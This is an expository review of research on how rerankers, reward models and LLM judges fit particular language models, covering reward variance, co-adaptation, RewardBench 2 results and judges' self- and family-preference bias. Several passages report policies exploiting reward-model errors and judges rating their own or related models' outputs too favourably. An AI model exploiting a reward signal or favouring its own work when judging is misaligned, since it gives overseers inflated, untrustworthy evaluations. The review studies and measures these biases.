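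Models can rank passages in a similar order but be distracted by them to very different degrees. One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the researchers had a language model write a passage that mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a common but mistaken belief. This passage was more distracting than one about other Willie Nelson songs for all seven models, but its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

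A reranker that always passes on the best three passages may still work after a model is replaced, because it needs only the right order, and the same order may suit many models. A component that decides whether a passage is safe to include needs a threshold, and a threshold set for a 70-billion-parameter model could let through passages that mislead a smaller one. The study concerns harmful passages, however, and these could rank similarly across models even if the most helpful of several good passages differs from model to model.

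### Training the reader as well

In the experiments so far, the reader stayed fixed while the researchers selected passages for it or tuned a component to it. Training both can create needs that neither had at the start. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, trained a selector to find passages that were difficult for one particular reader but still sufficient for a correct answer. If the reader answers correctly a fraction p of the time with a set of passages, and the target is c, the main part of the selector's reward is

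R = min(p/c, (1 − p)/(1 − c))

With a target of 0.5, passages receive the maximum reward of 1 if a small model answers correctly half the time when using them. The same passages receive 0 if a stronger model always answers correctly with them. The researchers then trained the reader on the selected passages and repeated the two steps, so that the selection adjusted to the reader's ability as it changed.

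This makes the selector model-specific by design, but its purpose is teaching. Sun and colleagues discard it after training and the reader then works with an ordinary retriever, so no one has to replace the reader while keeping the selector. Fitting passages to the reader's level also helped unevenly. Without the selector's training, the average score on three sets of questions fell from 44.2% to 42.2%, but the score on HotpotQA rose from 38.8% to 41.9%.

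In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang (2026) kept both trained parts in use. Their system, CoRAG, combines a reranker with a reader based on Llama-3-8B. During training, the reranker chose one document, the reader answered from it, and both received a reward of 1 if the answer contained the correct fact and 0 otherwise. The reranker learned to rank documents that had often led to correct answers above those that had not, and the reader learned to produce answers that earned the reward.

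They then replaced each trained part with its original version. These are the average percentages of correct answers over four sets of questions:

| | Original reader | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| Trained reranker | 63.4 | 70.8 |

The trained reranker added 1.6 points with the reader it was trained alongside and nothing with the original reader. Song and colleagues also attached it to the readers of two other systems, Self-RAG and InstructRAG, where it improved results only marginally and sometimes made them worse.

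The likely mechanism is *co-adaptation*, in which two parts trained together adjust to each other and lose some of their value when separated. If the reranker often puts a poor document first, a system with a fixed reader can correct this only by improving the reranker. In CoRAG, the reader can also learn to cope with it, which leaves fewer mistakes for the reranker to learn from. Consistent with this, shuffling the documents lowered the CoRAG reader's score on Natural Questions by 0.4 points and the InstructRAG reader's by 3.0. Song and colleagues suggest that the reader's tolerance weakened the pressure on the reranker to improve.

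Co-adaptation may not be the whole explanation, because the original reader, a Llama model, gained almost nothing from any trained reranker. Song and colleagues also trained a reranker on relevance labels that the Llama model had written, and it changed that model's average score by less than 0.1 points. Because tuning a reranker to that model produced hardly any gain, the experiment can't show how much gain a reranker would normally lose when transferred.

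The starting reranker may matter too. CoRAG started with a BGE reranker. When Wu and colleagues tuned a different BGE reranker to a fixed reader, its score on HotpotQA rose by only 0.06 points, compared with 1.8 for the reranker in their main experiments. To test co-adaptation directly, researchers could train two copies of the same reranker, one with a fixed reader and one with a reader that is also being trained, and then try both with a third model.

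When an operator replaces CoRAG's reader, losing the reader's training matters more than any mismatch with the reranker. Training both parts raised the average score by 7.3 points, and training only the reader raised it by 5.7. The operator loses that 5.7-point gain unless they train the new reader too.

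## The case that value lies in the pairing: reward models and policies

CoRAG's trained reranker helped the reader it was trained with but not the original reader. This dependence may be stronger for reward models, because a policy's weights change in response to the scores. A reward model built for one policy may score a new policy's answers just as accurately and still improve that policy much less.

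### Selecting answers and training on scores

To train a reward model on ranked pairs, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r(y₁) and r(y₂), into the probability that the first answer is the better one:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the first has a 73% chance of being better. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the answers people chose.

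The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same. Only the order of the scores matters, so the system returns an answer that scores 0.51 whether the others score 0.50 or 0.

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy. It writes answers to a set of training prompts, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is

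E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before training and λ is a constant. The second term penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the reward model. The size of the scores matters because an answer that scores only slightly above the policy's average changes the weights only slightly.

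### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues asked how long this kind of training takes to raise a policy's average reward by a given amount. Their answer depends on *reward variance*, a measure of how far apart the reward model places the answers that this particular policy writes:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])²]

Both y and y′ are answers drawn from the policy. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can have high accuracy and low variance.

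They proved that the time needed is at least a constant multiple of V^(−1/3), where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If all of a policy's likely answers get about the same score, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average score, so the gradient is close to zero. The proof also shows that the higher-order derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

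Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one good answer and 0 to all others. If a policy writes that answer with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). Policy A writes it half the time, so its variance is 0.25. Policy B writes it once in a thousand tries, so its variance is about 0.001, or about 1/250 of A's. The lower bound on training time scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is about 6.3 times as high for B as for A, ignoring hidden constants.

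Now add a second reward model that gives 1 only to a different answer, equally good, which B writes half the time and A once in a thousand tries. These are the variances:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the first answer | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Rewards the second answer | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Each policy writes one of the two good answers 50.1% of the time, so neither starts out better, but a different reward model is best for each. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 3, which uses much the same construction, states that for some pairs of reward models and two families of starting policies, the first reward model trains one family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, while the second does the reverse.

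Theorem 3 holds the policies' starting quality equal because a weak policy may learn slowly from any reward model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a training method that receives rewards only for final answers may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model. In a gain matrix, that would lower the weak policy's whole column.

The mismatch in the example arises because each reward model fails to reward one of the good answers. A reward model that gave 1 to both would have a variance of 0.25 for both policies. But even perfect accuracy would not guarantee a good fit. A reward model could rank every answer correctly but give 0.51 to a policy's good answers and 0.49 to its bad ones, with scores near 0 or 1 only for answers the policy almost never writes. If half the policy's answers are good, the variance is 0.0001, and the lower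 bound is nearly 14 times as long as at 0.25. An operator might run into this problem after moving to a stronger model, because a reward model that separates terrible answers from decent ones provides little training signal for a policy that writes only decent ones.

Theorem 3 applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them. The analysis also assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples, which can make a rare answer even harder to learn. With ten samples per prompt, policy B would write the first good answer in about 1% of batches.

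The theorem is also about speed, and a reward model that trains the policy slowly might eventually lead to the same result. Speed still matters in practice because developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts, before the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Training a reward model on the policy's own answers

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality and trained five reward models on its rankings of pairs of answers. The five differed in how many training prompts came with Pythia's own answers rather than answers from a public dataset.

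| Prompts with Pythia's answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |

They put all the scores on the same scale first, because doubling every score would quadruple the variance without adding any information.

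Training entirely on Pythia's answers doubled the variance compared with using none of them. It also made the reward model seven points more accurate on Pythia's answers and 13 points less accurate on the dataset's answers. If a new policy's answers resembled the dataset's, a reward model trained only on Pythia's answers would judge them less accurately than one that had never seen Pythia's answers. Training on a mixture with 75% Pythia answers avoided most of that loss: the reward model was ten points more accurate on the dataset's answers than the 100% version, and only 0.4 points less accurate on Pythia's. An operator who expects to change models could therefore protect a reward model by including other models' answers in its training data, with little loss of accuracy on the current model's answers.

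The researchers also altered ArmoRM to keep its rankings but shrink the gaps between scores, which lowered its reward variance to 0.111. Pythia improved much more slowly when trained with this version than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in quality, as scored by ArmoRM. Accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28, although the altered model, which is perfectly accurate by construction, heavily influences that figure. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

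For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM's score directly. With longer training, the gains from these substitute reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

The experiment can't show whether variance or accuracy on the policy's own answers matters more for the five trained reward models, because both rise together. But either would make a reward model's value depend on the policy.

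Razin and colleagues then used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model improved quality most, again as scored by ArmoRM, depended on the policy. But RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, so variance seems to depend partly on the reward model alone. Training with RM-Gemma-2B also raised the reward being trained on the most each time, but quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The experiment does not measure how much less useful a tuned reward model becomes when its policy is replaced, because none of the four was built for these policies.

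### The same base model, trained differently

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models in both selection and training. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each to select the best of 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests. The answers were generated by Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on example responses. Benchmark scores correlated with the selection results at 0.87.

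They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. The table leaves out three reward models with very low benchmark scores:

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (9 models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
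| Tulu (2 models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.)

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in selection, but they hardly improved the policy in training. Among reward models with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, the one built on Tulu raised the policy's average by 6.3 points, while two built on Llama Instruct raised it by 0.4 and 1.7.

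Llama Instruct and Tulu both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a pretrained model was not enough. A model's *lineage*, the chain of base model and later training stages it descends from, seems to be what matters. The reward model and policy did not have to be at the same stage, though. Two reward models built on a later version of Tulu, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, brought the policy to 59.8 and 59.9.

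A mismatch in the training data also reduced the benefit, but by less. Reward models built on Tulu and trained only on Skywork, a separate collection of preferences, raised the average by 2.9 and 4.4 points. The Tulu data include answers written by the Tulu policy, so this result may have the same cause as Razin and colleagues' finding about Pythia. But differences in data can't explain the poor results with Llama Instruct. A reward model built on it and trained only on the Tulu data brought the policy to 56.4, while two built on Tulu with the same data and settings brought it to 59.5 and 60.3.

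Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to how well the trained policy performed. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Once a reward model fits the policy and is reasonably accurate, further accuracy seems to add little in PPO.

These results cover only one policy, which is a serious weakness in the case for pair-fit. The reward models built on Llama Instruct may work poorly for training any policy. For example, their scores might be too close together to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty and the gap remained, which makes that explanation less likely. But to show that the pairing matters, they would also have to train Llama Instruct with both kinds of reward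 model. They also limited the PPO runs to reward models that divide text into tokens the same way as Tulu, so none came from an unrelated family such as Qwen.

One possible explanation for the weak results in training is that reward models slightly favour text from the model they are built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models built on the same base model ranked that model's answers higher than the other groups did. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore push the Tulu policy towards Llama's style of answer, whether or not that improves its results. They did not test whether this preference caused the weak results.

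The finding makes it harder to choose a base for a reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 models and found that replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative of similar size raised benchmark scores by up to 14%, but it did not train any policies. A team that chose a base by benchmark score could end up with a reward model that selects answers well but trains the team's own policy badly. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the data and methods behind a top reward model rather than the model itself.

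### Reward models that worked with a new policy

Two other studies moved a reward model between model families and still found substantial gains. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed that a policy changes as it trains, so the reward model gradually has to score different answers even without a swap. Their method alternates between the two models. The policy learns from the reward model, then the reward model learns to prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's, without further human labels. Training the two together could produce co-adaptation, as in CoRAG.

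The source policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward model was also built on Llama 3. To test transfer, the researchers used the reward model to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those of a fixed reference model, correcting for length. Mistral's win rate was 19.4% before training, 42.0% after training with the original reward model, and 46.8% with the updated one. The updates therefore added 4.8 points, even though they were made without using Mistral.

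The reward model also became more accurate in general. Its average score on the original RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, mostly because it did better on reasoning questions. Some of what it learned from Llama was probably useful for judging any model's answers. Without the correction for length, Mistral's gain from the updates was 8.2 points, which suggests longer answers account for part of that gain. How much of the benefit carried over to Mistral is unknown, because no one updated a reward model alongside Mistral for comparison.

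The original reward model raised Mistral's win rate by 22.6 points and, in a similar training run, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's by 21.2. The two policies may differ in how much they can gain from any reward model, but these results show no sign of the collapse that Malik and colleagues found within a single family.

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer with a reward model that scores unfinished work. In its system, several language-model agents with roles such as planning, solving and checking send one another messages. The reward model scores the conversation after each message. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, tries several possible next messages and uses the scores to decide which lines of work to continue.

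The scorer's training data came from attempts by agents built on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each attempt received +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the value of an intermediate message was the average result of the attempts that passed through it. The scores therefore depend on the agents by definition. A plan that Qwen usually fails to carry out gets a low value, even if a better model could carry it out.

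The researchers then replaced the agents with Llama 3.2-3B and kept the scorer, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. These are the gains in correct answers, in percentage points, over a search guided by the agents' own probabilities:

| Agents | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.4 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 11.2 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 |

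On three of the four tests, the new agents gained nearly as much as the old ones, but on GSM8K they gained little more than half as much. Retention is again unknown, because this compares two different policies and Yazdani and colleagues did not train a scorer on Llama. Part of the gain also comes from the scorer's size. A 1.5-billion-parameter version raised the Qwen agents' scores by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 13.4 for the larger one.

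Changing the type of problem may have lowered results more than changing the agents did. When the researchers kept the Qwen agents but used a scorer trained on a different dataset in the same general area, results were on average 5.8 points lower than with the matching scorer, but still 7.6 points higher than with no learned scorer.

### Whether the method of use explains the difference

Malik and colleagues' own results suggest that a reward model's performance depends on how it is used. The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at picking out good answers from the Tulu policy and among the worst at training it. The policy and reward models were the same in both cases, so the poor training results can't be due to an inability to judge Tulu's answers. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that a reward model can do well at one use and badly at the other. They note that a perfectly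 accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them.

*MASPRM* fits this explanation, since its scorer only chooses between messages and never changes the agents' weights. Mutual-Taught is less straightforward. Mistral's weights did change, through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes several answers, the reward model ranks them, and training reduces

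−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The reward appears nowhere in this formula. The reward model only decides which answer counts as y₊, so a narrow win has the same effect as a wide one. Reward models may therefore transfer well whenever the policy depends only on their rankings, even if its weights change.

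A second explanation is that the policy's answers change during training. In best-of-N selection, the answers always come from the original policy. PPO keeps updating the policy, which may begin to produce answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Mistral was trained with only one round of DPO, so it had less opportunity to shift toward such answers. Either the size of the scores or the change in the answers could explain the difference between PPO and the other methods.

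*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) helps separate these explanations. It used online DPO, which depends only on rankings but collects new answers from the policy throughout training. The task was creative writing, and the reward models were judges that compare two stories. Some judges gave a verdict directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge about pairs of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the same reference judge. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can therefore be misleading even when training doesn't use the size of the scores.

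The choice between the two kinds of judge also mattered more for larger policies. These are the differences in peak Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, when both judges had 4 billion parameters:

| Policy size (parameters) | Direct judge's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

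A judge's value therefore depended on the policy even though all the models here belong to one family, Qwen3. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and then declined, while the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of about 460 steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not establish the cause. The reference judge also gives direct verdicts, so it may share preferences with the direct judges. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too close to half to settle the question.

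Some evidence suggests that a reward model and a policy don't always need a shared lineage. *PoEM* (2026) trained a separate policy with each of five small reward models, two built on Llama 3.2 and three on Qwen3. All five had been trained on the same preference data as a larger reward model built on Llama 3.1. The policies trained with the largest Llama-based and the largest Qwen-based of the five both achieved the improvement in reward that the larger reward model would have produced. The policies all started from the same model, so at least one of these two reward models must have come from a different family than its policy.

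Shared preference data may matter more than a shared base. A weighted combination of the five small reward models explained 87% of the variation in the larger one's scores for different answers to the same prompt, compared with 55% for nine reward models from other groups. But the nine tended to score lower on benchmarks, so part of the difference may reflect quality.

*PoEM* measures success by the larger reward model's score, while Malik and colleagues used tests of the policy's abilities. A policy can raise its reward score without doing better on such tests, as Razin and colleagues saw with RM-Gemma-2B. To test lineage directly, researchers could build a reward model on each of two policies with the same preference data, then use both reward models to train both policies and to select answers from them. If lineage matters mainly in training, the advantage a policy gets from the reward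 model built on it should be large after PPO and close to zero in best-of-N selection.

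## Does approval by a second model show real quality?

*PoEM* counted a policy as improved when a larger reward model scored it higher, and the test of the Mistral policy in Mutual-Taught was how often GPT-4 preferred its answers. In both cases, the evidence is another model's approval. Treating that approval as a sign of general usefulness relies on an inference with three premises:

1. After tuning on model A, A scores the component's output higher.
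2. Model B, which had no part in the tuning, scores it higher too.
3. Only an improvement in quality would raise both scores.

If all three hold, quality has improved. Experiments test the first two but usually just assume the third.

That assumption is safe when the score counts correct answers, as it did for Wu and colleagues' reranker, but not when the score is a model's approval. Judges offer the best test of the assumption because researchers can sometimes check an answer's quality without relying on the judge's score.

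Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score for an answer as roughly the answer's quality plus the judge's bias towards it. Splitting that bias into a part common to many judges and a part particular to one gives

S_j(r) = Q(r) + c(r) + b_j(r)

where r is the answer, Q its quality, c the shared preference and b_j the bias of judge j alone. Suppose a developer trains a model against judge A, and this raises Q by 1, c by 3 and b_A by 4. A's score rises by 8 and B's by 4. Switching judges removes A's own bias, but B's score still overstates the improvement fourfold.

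### Better answers or a biased judge

A judge shows *self-preference* when it favours its own outputs more than their quality justifies. It shows *family preference* when it does the same for the outputs of related models, such as a larger version from the same developer.

A judge that prefers its own answers may not be biased. Chen and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B answer 500 general instructions, then asked each model which answer was better. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama split its choices evenly. Three other models' combined verdicts favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers.

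Their measure of self-preference is the difference between the two win rates:

E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ converts any number to a probability, as in the DPO formula. The same bias changes the win rate less when one answer is clearly better. A bias of 0.5 raises a win rate from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%. This matters when comparing judges. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, chose its own answers 93.0% of the time against a reference figure of 92.4%. For a weaker reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the figures were 53.8% and 49.0%. The second gap is eight times the first, but the bias that would be needed to produce it is only about twice as large.

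To separate bias from quality, researchers can use tasks where a program checks the answers, so that they know when the judge is wrong. Where no such check exists, they can hold an answer fixed and compare the rating from the model that wrote it with ratings from other judges. The answer's quality then cancels out:

S_A(r) − S_B(r) = b_A(r) − b_B(r)

The shared preference c(r) cancels out as well. Comparing judges can therefore reveal self-preference but not a preference they all share. Chen and colleagues' reference verdict has this limitation because it comes from three models. They found that it matched human annotators' choices on 74 of 100 pairs of answers.

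### Judging against criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models from five families each produced outputs and judged the outputs of all twelve. One set of tasks, IFEval, has instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. The other, LiveCodeBench, has programming problems, where the judge must decide whether a program would pass a particular test.

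The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge marked them as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated families. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. For family preference, the outputs of the judge's relatives replace its own. These are the ratios for six of the judges:

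| Judge | IFEval, own outputs | LiveCodeBench, own outputs | LiveCodeBench, relatives' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 |

On IFEval, most of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The LiveCodeBench evidence is much stronger, although GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake.

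A strong model's failures may also be subtler and so harder for any judge to catch. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained its failures. But gpt-oss-120b's ratio fell to 1.13 among the hardest programs, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias there.

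The remaining excess may not reflect a preference. A model that misread a problem when writing a program may misread it again when checking the program. The effect on someone relying on the verdict is the same, but telling such a judge to be impartial would not help. Making judges reason for longer did not help on IFEval either. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

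Replacing one judge with a committee helped more. A majority vote of five judges, one from each family, lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be sure of.

The committee's remaining errors bear on the third premise. Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that every model had failed, so that the correct verdict was always "not met". If the judges' mistakes were independent, the judges would agree only as often as chance predicts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.31 on IFEval (only 60 outputs) and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench (1,850 outputs). Judges from five families therefore tended to pass the same failed outputs, so a second judge's approval partly repeated the first judge's mistake, even though these tasks have objectively correct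 verdicts.

### The same answer under different judges

Most writing has no program to check it, so researchers compare judges instead. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that practising doctors had asked a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven.

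On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, and all eight judges favoured their own. The table compares this measure with a simpler one, the share of rival answers that a judge ranked below its own:

| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Places higher than outside judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
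| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Outside judges ranked Opus's answers near the top, so by their standard most of Opus's high self-rating was justified. They ranked the Qwen models' answers near the bottom, but both Qwen judges ranked those answers higher. By the simpler measure, however, Opus looks the most biased and the Qwen models seem to have little bias.

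Part of the effect comes from using ranks. A judge that moves its own answer up one place must move another answer down. If the outside judges all do this, a fair judge will appear to favour its own answers by about 0.15 places at the average level of bias. That could account for around half of the smallest result in the table, but very little of GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

The two judges in each model family also ranked that family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, but combining it with the figure of 1.22 gives separate estimates. The model that wrote an answer ranked it about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and the other model in its family ranked it about 1.2 places higher. Swapping one model for another from the same developer would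 therefore leave most of this bias in place, so approval from another model in the same family is poor evidence of quality.

Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known which rankings were closer to expert opinion. A judge might sometimes be right about a strength in its own answer that other judges missed. But when two judges each rank their own answer above the other's, at least one is wrong.

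Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference without any model judging its own text. They used four open-weight families, and the judge from each family compared pairs of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counting as half a win:

| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other judges | Gap between own and rival families, same judge | Gap between judges, same family's answers |
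|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The fourth column compares how often a judge chose its own family's answers with how often it chose the others'. That comparison mostly reflects how good each family's answers were (correlation 0.95), and it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral. The last column compares different judges on the same answers, and there Qwen and Yi show the same family preference. Retention uses two numbers from one column for the same reason.

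Two human annotators also compared some of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues added the annotators' agreed verdicts to their statistical model, the family effect did not shrink, so quality as the annotators judged it doesn't explain the effect. The effect was also large enough to change results, since panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates disagreed with a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

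### What causes self-preference

Two papers from 2024 proposed different causes of self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues linked it to perplexity, on the theory that judges favour text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

Awuni and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that judges prefer text with lower perplexity, meaning text they find more predictable. The average token in an answer from a judge's own model family was about twice as probable to that judge as the average token in an answer from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the judges' estimated preference for their own family by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability caused 61% of the preference, because a third factor could make text both more predictable and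 better by the judge's standards.

Pombal and colleagues found that predictability did not fully explain the judges' ratios. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found easiest to predict, the average ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where the reference was again a vote among judges. But a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own text may be the most predictable text in it.

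Their evidence for self-recognition is clearer but hard to interpret. They asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition might lead a judge to favour its own outputs, but a judge might also be more likely to claim a program when it sees nothing wrong with it.

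In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements, such as a character or an event, instead of writing text. Each model chose 20 of 200 ready-made elements, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

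Without labels, judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. This result depends on excluding two of the ten judges, which gave nearly everything the same few scores. With all ten, the basic analysis showed a preference of 0.18 points, but a version that let the effect vary between judges showed none.

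The researchers then told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher, regardless of which model had made them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

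This seems to conflict with the medical study, where showing judges the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The difference may be because a label such as "your own" is unambiguous, whereas a model may not connect a name like GPT-5.6 Sol with itself. Hiding names does not remove the bias, since the medical judges still showed it when names were hidden.

Written style is a likely source of the remaining bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite two models' answers in the same style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B. This fits Chae and colleagues' finding that the preference disappeared when there was no text, and therefore no written style.

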